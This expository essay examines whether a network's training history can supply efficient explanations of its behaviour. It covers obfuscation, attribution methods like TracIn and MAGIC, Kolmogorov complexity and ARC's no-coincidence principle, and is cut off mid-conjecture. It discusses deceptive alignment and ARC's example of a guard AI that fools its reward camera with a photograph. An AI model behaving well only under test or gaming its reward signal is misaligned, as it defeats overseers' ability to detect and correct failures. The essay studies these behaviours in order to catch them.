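# Training history as an explanation: does everything that optimization builds into a network have an efficient explanation?

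## Background: trained networks, obfuscated programs and the claim at issue

Neural networks are the programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, produces each network by adjusting a long list of numbers until the program does well at some task. The people who run the procedure usually cannot say how the resulting program works. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that aims to align future machine learning systems with human interests, conjectures that an explanation nevertheless exists, and that a second program could assemble it efficiently by following the training as it happens. The explanation would be meant to let an algorithm predict what the network will do, including on inputs that nobody has tried, but it might be as long as the network and just as unreadable.

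Cryptographers know how to rewrite a program so that it behaves exactly as before but nobody can feasibly work out from the code how it operates. This is awkward for this conjecture, because a trained network is a program too. The question is whether having been trained makes a network any easier to explain than a program that someone scrambled on purpose.

### Weights, gradient descent and the training history

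A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of words, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a factor called a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The wiring between the units, called the architecture, stays the same, so the weights alone determine what the network computes. Researchers write the whole list of weights as θ. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 175 billion weights.

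At the start the weights are random and the outputs are useless. Gradient descent improves them in small steps. At each step the training program draws a batch of examples, runs the network on them and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs fall from the desired ones. It then works out, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Finally it moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

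θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ),

where Bₜ is the batch at step t, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes (the gradient) and η is a small number that sets the length of the step.

A network that multiplies its input by a single weight w is enough to show the arithmetic. Let w be 1, and let the training example pair the input 2 with the desired output 6. The network outputs 2, the squared error is 16, and the slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With η at 0.05, the weight moves from 1 to 1.8 and the error falls to 5.76. Real training adjusts billions of weights at once, many thousands of times, and nobody decides what a given weight is for. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a 2025 survey of efforts to reverse-engineer networks, likewise observes that developers design the training process and the network's abilities come out of it.

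The training history, or transcript, is the full record of a training run: the starting weights, the random seed from which the computer generates its "random" choices, the order of the data, and every update to every weight. Training a network with a million weights for 100,000 steps produces a hundred billion individual changes. Much of this record is redundant, since anyone with the training code, the data and the seed could rerun the training. But different runs can end in the same weights, and only the history contains the order in which the network's parts took shape and the examples that prompted each change.

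### Programs that hide how they work

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that its code becomes unintelligible but it still does the same thing. Programmers have long done this by hand, using misleading names and pointless detours that make the code tedious to decipher. Cryptographers want a guarantee that deciphering it is infeasible. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, began with the most natural version of that guarantee, the "virtual black box". It requires that anyone who can efficiently compute something from the obfuscated code could also have computed it by only running the program on inputs of their choice. They proved that no method can guarantee this for all programs. Their proof constructs programs whose source code anyone can recover from any program that computes the same function, however obfuscated, but which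 no efficient algorithm can recover from inputs and outputs alone.

The proof does not rule out a weaker guarantee that the same group proposed. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) defines it for circuits, which are programs with inputs of a fixed length. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, then once both are obfuscated, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than a coin toss at guessing which result came from which original. For example, one program might compute (a + b)² and the other a² + 2ab + b², with some code that does nothing added to make their lengths equal. After obfuscation, nobody can feasibly tell which formula the original used.

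A standard argument about hidden triggers shows how strong this promise is. It compares two programs. The first, the blank, outputs 0 on every input. The second, the lock, contains a long string r, applies a function G to its input, and outputs 1 only if the result equals r. G stretches short strings into strings twice as long that no efficient test can tell from random ones. Because G has far fewer possible outputs than there are strings of that length, a randomly chosen r is almost certainly not one of them. The lock then behaves exactly like the blank, so the obfuscated versions of the two look alike. Now suppose r is instead G(s) for some secret input s. No efficient test can tell this r from a random one, so the obfuscated lock still looks like the obfuscated blank, even though it outputs 1 on s. Someone who has only the finished code therefore has no efficient way to tell a program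 that always outputs 0 from one with a secret trigger. Testing is unlikely to find the trigger either, because it is one input in about 10⁶⁰ if inputs are 200 bits long.

Whether such obfuscators exist depends on unproved assumptions, as nearly everything in cryptography does. Earlier constructions relied on assumptions invented for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai needed only four assumptions, all about problems long studied for other reasons. Their result still holds against ordinary computers, but a quantum computer would break one of the four, as *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) points out. Nobody has yet found a construction that relies on equally well-studied assumptions and would survive a quantum attack.

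The Alignment Research Center accepts in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that if someone had obfuscated a network's weights in this way, the standard ways of analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. The post describes obfuscation as hiding everything except input-output behaviour. That is closer to the virtual black box than to the weaker guarantee cryptographers can actually give, but the weaker guarantee is enough for the hidden trigger. Many programs are still easy to read, because obfuscation rules out only an efficient method of reading finished code that works on every program.

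### Why a trained network might be different

If some programs are unreadable to every efficient reader, we need a reason to expect trained networks to be readable. The fact that nobody deliberately scrambled them is weak evidence, because gradient descent lowers the loss without regard to legibility. Barak and colleagues remark that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs" and that programmers have to work hard to keep their code out of it, which nobody does for a neural network.

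In reply, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights, so the finished weights need not be legible. An obfuscator starts from an intelligible program, which anyone watching it work would have seen. Similarly, a network acquires its structure gradually, through steps that whoever runs the training can observe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes two programs. A training program turns random bits into weights, while an explaining program receives the same random bits, follows the same run, and builds up an explanation as the network develops.

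A complete record still falls short of an explanation. A log of every electrical signal in a pocket calculator would contain all the information about how it does long division, but few people could learn the method from it. ARC has to show that something can efficiently turn the record into a usable account, which involves several separate claims.

### Four claims of increasing strength

A *regularity* is a fact about a network's behaviour that would be very unlikely according to a simple calculation that treats the network's parts as unrelated. The most important example is the success of training: a trained network has a far lower loss on its training data than a network with random weights. *Structure* is whatever in the weights makes a regularity hold. An *explanation*, which ARC writes as π, is a formal string that lets an algorithm predict the network's behaviour from its weights.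 Each of the four claims below includes the one before it and adds a requirement.

1. The *existence claim*: every regularity in a trained network has an explanation.
2. The *size claim*: the explanation is not much longer than the network.
3. The *findability claim*: a program can find the explanation alongside training, at a cost comparable to that of training.
4. The *usefulness claim*: the explanation answers questions that matter, such as how often the network would fail badly.

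A circuit with three inputs illustrates what it means for an explanation to exist. The circuit outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are also both 1. Each condition holds for a quarter of all inputs, so if the two were independent, the output would be 1 for one input in sixteen. The true figure is one in eight because both conditions depend on x₂, and an explanation only needs to point this out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes that every surprising fact about a trained network has a reason of this general kind, however elaborate. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* traces this belief to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who holds that when an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

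Sometimes the reason is short. Suppose a network takes a hundred yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 on 49 per cent of their possible combinations, where a rough calculation predicts 50. The reason may be that only the first ten inputs have any effect. An explanation can state that in a line, after which an algorithm has just 1,024 cases to check. But the existence claim doesn't guarantee a short explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule about their neighbours. The rule fits in perhaps 200 bits, but a statistical link between distant cells might arise only from the behaviour of one particular pattern of 250 cells. Any explanation would have to describe that pattern, so it would be longer than the program it explains. For networks, ARC claims more specifically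 that the length of π should be at most some constant multiple of the length of θ.

A short explanation may still be hard to find. Consider a program that cubes its input and outputs the remainder on division by a fixed number N. If N is 55, the program never gives the same output for two different inputs between 0 and 54, which would be extremely unlikely for a function chosen at random. This happens because neither of 55's prime factors, 5 and 11, is one more than a multiple of 3. If N instead has six hundred digits and is the product of two primes of the same sort, the explanation is still just the two primes, which together take up no more room than N. Yet no known method can recover them from N on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, and nobody could confirm the regularity by testing. Whoever multiplied the primes to make N already has the explanation. ARC hopes that a network's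 training history will similarly supply explanations for what training builds into it. But if N entered the training run ready-made, for instance as an item in the data, the history would contain N and not its factors. The size claim would still hold for that network, but the explaining program would have no evident way to find the factors.

Usefulness is the reason ARC wants the other three claims. *Competing with sampling* illustrates it with a network whose output is catastrophic only when three conditions hold together. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent, so the chance of catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating that chance by sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the catastrophes, would take about 10¹⁸ runs. An algorithm that uses the structure can measure the three conditions separately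 with about three million runs.

Even a short explanation that takes little compute to use might not be so helpful. Suppose an explanation lets an algorithm estimate failure rates as accurately as a million test runs would, measured by average squared error, and the network fails on one input in a billion. An algorithm that always answered "zero" would easily meet this standard. Its squared error would be 10⁻¹⁸, while the average for the million test runs would be about 10⁻¹⁵, because they usually find no failure but very occasionally find one and so overstate the rate a thousandfold. Yet zero would be the wrong answer for a system that handles a billion requests a day, since it would fail about once a day.

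### What ARC wants the explanations for

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account of two weeks at its Berkeley office, says that ARC had a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract among AI safety organisations, but its work has a practical motive. Developers judge a network mainly by testing it, which works only if the inputs they have tested resemble the ones they have not. That assumption is weakest where the stakes are highest. A failure may be too rare to turn up in any feasible number of tests. Worse, a capable network might behave well under test and differently afterwards, which researchers call deceptive alignment. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* argues that good estimates read directly from the weights of the most advanced models should make it possible to catch deceptive alignment during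 training. Developers could then train the network to lower the estimated rate of catastrophe without ever having seen a catastrophe.

Christiano came back as executive director in 2026 and explained why in *Returning to ARC*. He bases the plan on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it, and he gives this less than even odds.

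## What it can mean to explain a network by its training

People who explain a network's behaviour by its training may mean any of four things: that the behaviour lowered the loss, so training kept it; that a complete log of the run accounts for the behaviour, update by update; that a short program would reproduce the weights; or that somebody has recorded how the mechanism behind the behaviour formed. These are easy to confuse because all four draw on the same training history. ARC wants explanations for situations where someone cannot run the network on the inputs that matter, and there each kind helps answer different questions.

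### Selection: the behaviour lowered the loss

The simplest explanation is that a network recognises cats because training adjusted its weights until it did. This resembles the evolutionary explanation of a polar bear's white coat. The same kind of explanation applies to any network that training has made good at its task, and giving it doesn't require looking at the weights. It also supports the prediction that the network will keep recognising cats in pictures like the ones it trained on.

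ARC's standard example of what such an account leaves out is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Training rewards the AI whenever a camera shows the diamond, and by the end of training the camera nearly always does. One network might achieve this by locking the doors against thieves, and another by fixing a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The explanation "It acts this way because acting this way kept the diamond on camera" is true of both. We can correctly predict from it what the camera will show tomorrow, but not whether the vault will still contain a diamond.

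Researchers at ARC call such explanations teleological, because they go straight from an agent's purpose and competence to the result. People use them every day. For example, most customers expect a bakery to have bread because selling bread is the baker's job, without knowing anything about the ovens. An explanation of a capable AI could hardly avoid such steps, since the AI will deal with people and programs that have purposes. But a purely teleological explanation applies whether the AI does the work honestly or tampers, and it is hard to say how many teleological steps are safe.

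More varied training helps only a little. If the developers add a second camera, a network that uses one photograph fails, but a network that uses two succeeds. A selection account can rule out only networks that training already penalised, so, like testing, it can't rule out a network that would fail only in situations that were never tried.

### The complete record: every update adds up

A log of the training run contains far more than the fact that training succeeded. Under a simplifying assumption, it even yields an exact formula for the network's output on any input. Write fₜ(x) for the output on input x at time t, and suppose that the training steps are so small that the weights move continuously. Each training example xᵢ has a desired output yᵢ. If training uses all the examples at every moment, the weights θ move down the slope of the total loss:

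dθ/dt = − Σᵢ L′(fₜ(xᵢ), yᵢ) ∇fₜ(xᵢ).

Here L′ is the rate at which the loss on an example changes as the output changes, and ∇fₜ(xᵢ) lists how fast the output on xᵢ changes with each weight. Their product is the slope of that example's loss, by the chain rule. The output on some other input x changes only because the weights change, so

dfₜ(x)/dt = ∇fₜ(x) · dθ/dt.

Putting the first equation into the second and adding up over the whole run, from time 0 to time T, gives

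f_T(x) = f₀(x) − ∫₀ᵀ Σᵢ L′(fₜ(xᵢ), yᵢ) ∇fₜ(x)·∇fₜ(xᵢ) dt.

The trained network's output on x is the untrained network's output plus one contribution from each training example. Two factors determine the size of a contribution. L′ measures how wrong the network still was on that example, and in which direction. The product of the two gradients measures how much a weight change that moves the output on xᵢ also moves the output on x. An example therefore makes a large contribution if the network kept getting it wrong while its outputs on that example and on x depended on the same weights.

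The formula correctly divides up the change in output among the examples in one training run, but it is a poor guide to what would have happened in a different run. The one-weight network from the previous section, which multiplies its input by w, shows this. Suppose w starts at 1 again, but training uses two examples, one pairing the input 2 with the output 6 as before and the other pairing 1 with 3. Training moves w to 3, so the output on the input 5 rises from 5 to 15. The formula attributes 8 of this increase of 10 to the first example and 2 to the second. Yet training on either example alone would also have moved w to 3 and the output to 15.

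Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, drew a much larger conclusion from the formula. A kernel machine is an older kind of program that measures how similar a new input is to each stored training example, multiplies each similarity by a coefficient, and adds up the results. The formula has this form if similarity is measured by the product of the gradients, added up over the training run (the "path kernel"). Domingos concluded that a network's weights are in effect training examples laid on top of one another, and that this makes networks much easier to interpret. But an ordinary kernel machine uses the same coefficients for every new input, while here, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark after the proof, the coefficients depend on the input. Finding them requires ∇fₜ(x) at every moment of training, which means running every intermediate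 version of the network on x. That takes far more computation than running the finished network once.

Two slightly earlier methods divided up the loss instead of the output. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, multiplied each weight's movement at each step by the slope of the loss in that direction, which gives every weight a share of every change in the training loss. In one image classifier, only 50.66 per cent of the weights moved in a helpful direction at an average step, and the first and last layers raised the loss over the whole run. A selection story about a single weight at a single step would therefore be wrong almost half the time. The TracIn method of Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, credits each training example with the drop in loss on a chosen test item at the steps that used the example. These shares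 add up exactly to the total drop, but computing them requires choosing the test item in advance or replaying the training, so in practice TracIn relies on a few saved checkpoints. Even so, when the researchers deliberately mislabelled a tenth of an image dataset, the top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two rival methods.

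The exact formula no longer depends on infinitely small steps. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for AdamW, a widely used training algorithm that also takes account of earlier gradients. The sum reproduced every classification made by three small networks when each update was followed through 100 intermediate points. With only ten points, it reproduced 74.8 per cent of the answers of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The full sum has a term for every combination of training step, weight, example and output. A million weights, 100,000 steps and 10,000 examples would produce 10¹⁵ terms for each output, which are no easier to understand than the weights themselves. Eichin and colleagues therefore combine the terms into coarser totals. For EuroLLM-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, totals from 37 checkpoints show two phases. Layers that process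 each position in the text separately account for most of the early progress, while attention layers, which carry information between positions, contribute more after about step 60,000. Eichin and colleagues say that they did not design the method to give causal explanations. Its scores predicted the effect of removing training data about as well as TracIn's did, but neither method did well.

Predicting what happens when data are missing takes a different calculation. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduces a method that works backwards through every training step to find how the final loss on a test item would respond to slightly more or less emphasis on each training example. The method keeps the seed and the data order fixed, so its predictions are about one particular network. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often confuse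 this with predicting how networks trained on the altered data would behave on average. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the losses with their predictions. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, where the best earlier methods reached 0.25, and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model with two billion weights, where earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions got worse when more of the data was missing, and each test item took three to five times as much computation as training the network.

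This accuracy has not so far extended to a long training run that starts from random weights. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 86 million and 152 million weights on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. They traced how the models learned to add and then multiply, having seen only the opposite order in training. Over the smaller model's 30,518 steps, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7 per cent of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth produced finite scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2, which is close to chance with so few retrainings. Over windows of 100 steps in the larger model, the typical correlation was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. Rankings of individual pieces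 of text did not carry over to runs with other seeds, but some cruder facts did not depend on them. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples from one stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random.

ARC wants to explain one particular network, so it can accept rankings that hold for only one run. The failure over the full run is more worrying, because ARC's explaining program would also have to combine thousands of small changes into one account. But the program would not multiply derivatives together, so it would not necessarily fail in the same way.

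Training by reinforcement learning, in which a network generates its own attempts and receives rewards for them, is even harder to trace. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a habit in a language model with 1.5 billion weights by rewarding some early responses for containing a nonsense word. These responses did cause the habit, since leaving them out in a closely matched experiment made it 15 to 35 percentage points less frequent, while leaving out as many random ones made no difference. Standard attribution methods located the responsible training steps at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to the habit, did just as well or better in two of three runs. Results for individual responses changed from run to run. The only signal that held up in all three runs came from the gradient of the nonsense word alone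 instead of the whole response.

The training record can therefore help to find bad labels and, over short stretches of training, predict the effect of leaving out data. But these uses concern the data, or networks that nobody trained. None of these methods can predict the network's output on a new input with less computation than running the network takes.

### The recipe: a short program that reproduces the weights

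The training code, data and random seed describe a trained network completely, because they are enough to rerun the training. Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, uses the example of AlphaZero, a board-game program that learned by playing against itself and had no training set. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the finished network. Suppose the network has 50 million weights of 16 bits each, or 800 million bits. The code might be 100,000 characters long, which is 800,000 bits, and the seed adds a few hundred more. The code and seed together are then about a thousand times shorter than the weights.

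The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on some fixed universal computer. A string of zeros has a very low complexity. Most strings have a complexity about equal to their own length, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs are shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ strings of n bits has a program that short. AlphaZero's weights are extremely unusual by this standard, because the training recipe is a short program that outputs them.

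Still, the recipe is close to useless for prediction. Suppose training takes as much computation as ten billion runs of the finished network, and someone with only the recipe wants to know how often the network blunders in a certain kind of position. They would have to repeat all that computation to recover the weights, and would then still have to find the answer. The recipe doesn't help with the diamond either, because nobody can tell by reading a guard's training code and seed whether the run will produce the honest guard or the one with the photograph. Biderman and colleagues likewise warn that researchers could find a training procedure that reliably gives the result they want and still have no idea why it works.

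Theorists have several ways to account for running time. One is the *time-bounded* complexity Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps, where t may depend on the length of x. AlphaZero's recipe counts as such a program if t is large enough for the whole of training. If t only leaves time to write the weights out, the shortest program may be nearly as long as a list of them.

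*Logical depth*, introduced by the physicist Charles Bennett, measures the computation needed to carry out a short recipe for an object. Bennett's *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) treats an object's shortest program as its most plausible explanation, and that program's running time as the length of its most plausible history. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it within d steps could itself be shortened by at least s bits. A network is therefore deep if no equally economical program produces its weights without most of the training.

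*Sophistication* separates structure from noise. It is the length of the shortest program that describes a set of strings that contains x and in which x looks like a random choice. A sequence of coin tosses has almost no sophistication, because "all strings of this length" is a suitable set. For AlphaZero, a suitable set might be all the networks that the same code would produce from different seeds. The three measures compare as follows, using the round numbers above.

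| A string of 800 million bits | Kolmogorov complexity | Sophistication | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Tiny | Tiny | Shallow |
| Coin tosses | About 800 million bits | Tiny | Shallow |
| AlphaZero's weights | At most about 800,000 bits | At most about 800,000 bits | Deep, unless training has a shortcut |

Sophistication appeals to ARC because it treats unusual weights as a typical draw from an unusual distribution, and ARC already has some methods for predicting what typical random networks do. But if the description of that distribution has no time limit, it may again be a training run that takes too much computation to repeat.

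Winer tentatively proposes a series of programs, starting with one that is short and slow, in which each program is longer and faster than the last. For AlphaZero, the series would begin with the 800,000-bit recipe and end with something close to the finished weights. The programs in between would have to contain some of the results of training in a form that saves work. If each were twice as long as the one before, ten doublings would cover the whole range, and the complete series would be only about twice as long as the weights, which would satisfy the size claim. However, nobody has written down the intermediate programs for AlphaZero or shown how an algorithm would use them to predict its play. Winer calls these ideas half-baked and admits that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example.

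### The mechanism, recorded as it forms

When ARC proposes to watch training, it wants an account of the working parts that training builds, not the log or the recipe as such. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, has argued for a related approach on different grounds. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she recalled that Europeans long admired small birds for their hospitality in raising cuckoo chicks. Only the cuckoo's evolutionary history showed that the birds were being tricked. Similarly, a researcher who examines only a finished network can easily make up a pleasing story about what a part is for. The part may be left over from an earlier stage, like the human tailbone, or be a side effect that never had a use. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), Saphra adapted a famous remark about biology and evolution: "Nothing makes sense in AI except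 in the light of stochastic gradient descent."

Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, give the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond to only one class of image. Researchers hoped that such neurons would make networks readable, but later experiments showed that they make the networks perform worse. Researchers then examined training and found that these neurons were remnants of its early phase, so explaining them by their usefulness would have been wrong.

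Saphra concedes that observing training is not enough to support claims about causes, which require interventions. She also allows that some claims need no history, much as people knew what eyes were for long before Darwin. She proposes that researchers repeat their analysis on several intermediate checkpoints. ARC wants something much more demanding, an account that covers all the structure in the network and that an algorithm can use without human help.

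Several recent studies track how networks develop during training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) covers 1,314 checkpoints of language models with three different designs. The models all passed through phases in which their predictions followed the statistics of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences. Someone with a table of word pairs could therefore roughly predict the output of a model in the second phase without running it. But this description of the models' behavior doesn't explain how the weights produce those predictions.

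*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a single attention head, a component that carries information from one place in a text to another. In a model with 160 million weights, this head put 0.9 per cent of its attention on a word's second mention at step 2,000, 84.9 per cent at step 3,000 and 93.4 per cent at the end of training. Someone comparing the checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000 could hardly miss the change, but the researchers picked out the head in the finished model and then traced it backwards. An explaining program running alongside training would have to notice the head at around step 2,500, among many other components, without knowing which would turn out to matter.

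An early attempt to work forwards from the updates had mixed results. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* recorded every update, example by example, while a language model with 12.2 million weights was trained. The record filled 882 gigabytes, roughly 18,000 times the space that the finished weights would need at four bytes each. The paper then searched the record for weights that changed sharply whenever certain words appeared in the training text. It found one neuron whose weights did so at the word "war", and switching that neuron off changed 56 per cent of the model's predictions of that word. A search based on the neurons' activity in the finished model had missed it. The method failed almost completely for a neuron in an early layer. Switching that neuron off affected the prediction of 330 different words and symbols, of which the method had identified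 only eight.

The best example of a mechanism comes from the network that adds numbers modulo 113. Eichin and colleagues noticed in their totals that the middle layers seemed to develop a way of representing the numbers, and that the first and last layers then adjusted to it. To test this, they copied two of the finished network's inner layers into a new network whose other weights were random. The new network learned to add correctly within 200 steps, whereas the original had needed about 1,900 and had first memorised its training examples. This experiment confirmed the role of the copied layers, which the training record had only suggested.

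An account of this kind could settle the question about the diamond. Suppose a record showed that, partway through training, the guard had acquired one part that estimates where the diamond is and another that chooses actions to keep it there. An algorithm could then work out what the guard would do if a thief came through the roof, even if no thief had done so in training. If the second part instead chose actions according to the predicted camera image, the same algorithm could predict that a photograph would serve as well as the diamond. ARC intends its explanation π in this sense, although the formal definition requires only accurate predictions and does not mention parts or purposes.

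A mechanism can also change after it forms. Biderman and colleagues describe how induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, form abruptly early in training, but language models rely on them less as they memorise particular tasks. An entry that was correct at step 5,000 might therefore be misleading by the end, so the explaining program has to revise its account as well as extend it. It is also unclear what an entry should look like. Winer writes that ARC doesn't have a complete list of the kinds of structure that training can produce, or a good way to encode them.

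## The no-coincidence principle and its computational form

ARC's confidence that every regularity in a network has an explanation comes from mathematics, where people often have good grounds for believing unproved statements. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, traces many such beliefs to what he calls the no-coincidence principle: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

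The reason is often a *heuristic argument* rather than a proof. Such an argument estimates a quantity by assuming that things are independent until someone points out a connection, and people then revise the estimate.

### Coincidences and their reasons

Mathematicians believe that the decimal digits of π behave like random ones, so that each digit makes up a tenth of them, each pair of digits a hundredth of the pairs, and so on. Nobody has proved this. Gowers points out that, for all anyone knows, every digit from some point on might be 0 or 1. He believes otherwise because a bias would need a reason, and nearly every reason he can imagine would have produced a clear bias within the first million digits. If 3 made up 11 per cent of those digits instead of 10, it would appear 110,000 times, whereas in a million random digits it would appear 100,000 times, give or take about 300. When Gowers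 wrote, computers had calculated 62.8 trillion digits of π without revealing any pattern.

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/log n. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(log n)², and a correction for small divisors raises this by about a third. The resulting heuristic argument predicts 440,368 pairs below 100 million, and there are 440,312. It also predicts that the pairs never run out, so it would take an outrageous coincidence for them to stop. ARC's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers the possibility that they do stop. The reason might be an argument that everyone had overlooked, or it might be completely beyond human understanding. ARC hopes for an algorithm that turns heuristic arguments into estimates. *Towards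 a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) restates the no-coincidence principle as the claim that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it to such an algorithm.

Sometimes an apparent coincidence turns out to have a reason. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which looks like a whole number to twelve decimal places. Gowers explains that it is the sum of a series that begins with 640,320³ and 744, and that all the other terms are tiny. The example also shows how the principle differs from ordinary induction. Someone extrapolating from the twelve nines would expect them to continue forever, but the series explains both why they appear and why they stop.

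ARC's favourite example is Chebyshev's bias. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and in the long run the two kinds are equally common. Yet the primes with remainder 3 are nearly always slightly ahead. Below 100 there are 13 of them and 11 of the other kind, and they first fall behind at 26,861. This happens because the count that balances evenly includes squares and higher powers of primes as well as the primes themselves, with smaller weights for the powers. The square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1, so squares make up part of the remainder-1 count and fewer primes are needed to balance it.

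Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak made this argument precise in 1994. They calculated that the primes with remainder 3 lead 99.59 per cent of the time, measured on a logarithmic scale, but they needed two unproved assumptions. One was the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, the functions number theorists use to count primes by remainder. That hypothesis became a theorem in November 2026, but the result still depends on the other assumption, the linear independence hypothesis. Each zero of an L-function adds a wave to the difference between the two counts, and the zero's height determines the wave's frequency. The hypothesis is that no combination of these heights with whole-number coefficients adds up to exactly zero, which prevents the waves from repeatedly lining up.

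The principle does not require a reason for every oddity. Six 9s in a row appear within the first 800 digits of π, which Gowers finds surprising but not surprising enough to demand an explanation. The chance of six identical digits in a row in a random string of that length is a little less than 1%. He also restricts the principle to natural statements, roughly those that people can state without arbitrary constants. Otherwise anyone could create a coincidence by describing the digits of π in enough detail.

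### A proof can be far longer than a reason

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the primes. It is equivalent to the statement that the number of primes up to n differs from a certain smooth estimate by not much more than √n. Coin tosses vary by a similar amount, with a million tosses producing 500,000 heads, give or take about 500. Treating the primes as random, apart from a few obvious constraints, therefore gives a short reason to expect the hypothesis to hold. Gowers put its probability at 90 per cent or more, partly for this kind of reason.

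The first proof was vastly longer. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It also covers Dirichlet L-functions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day after its release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof of the original hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and notes that the checks confirm the proof without explaining it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page draft, still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

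The first proof was much longer than necessary. On 25 November a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than 1/200 the length of the original but still far longer than the comparison with coin tosses. Gowers credits the mathematician Don Zagier with an observation that may explain the difference. Many problems in number theory are hard because they require a proof that nothing unusual happens, and in such cases there may be no striking structure for a proof to use.

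DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, considers what would follow if every good reason came with a reasonably short proof. Under a widely held assumption about computation, the shortest proofs of a great many true logical formulas are exponentially long. So either mathematicians somehow come across only the truths that have short proofs, or good reasons don't always lead to short proofs. ARC accepts the second possibility, which is why its version of the principle does not require proofs.

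DeDeo also offers an apparent counterexample to the principle itself. The logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to n, is too high for every n checked so far. But Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for infinitely many n, and the smallest known region where this happens is near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. DeDeo writes that mathematicians have been unable for more than a century to explain why the crossing comes so late. However, the squares of primes explain much of the delay, just as they explain Chebyshev's bias, because they take up part of the total that the estimate counts. Under the assumptions that Rubinstein and Sarnak used, the estimate is too low only about one four-millionth of the time on a logarithmic scale, so a very late first crossing is not very surprising.

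### ARC's conjecture about circuits

The Alignment Research Center wanted a version of the principle precise enough to be true or false, so it turned to circuits. A circuit is *reversible* if each of its gates turns different inputs into different outputs, so that anyone could run it backwards. A reversible circuit on 3n bits therefore only shuffles the 2³ⁿ possible strings. ARC gives such a circuit C the property P(C) if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. It conjectures that there is an algorithm V, the verifier, that receives C together with an advice string π, runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input), and meets two conditions:

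1. For every C with the property, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1.
2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

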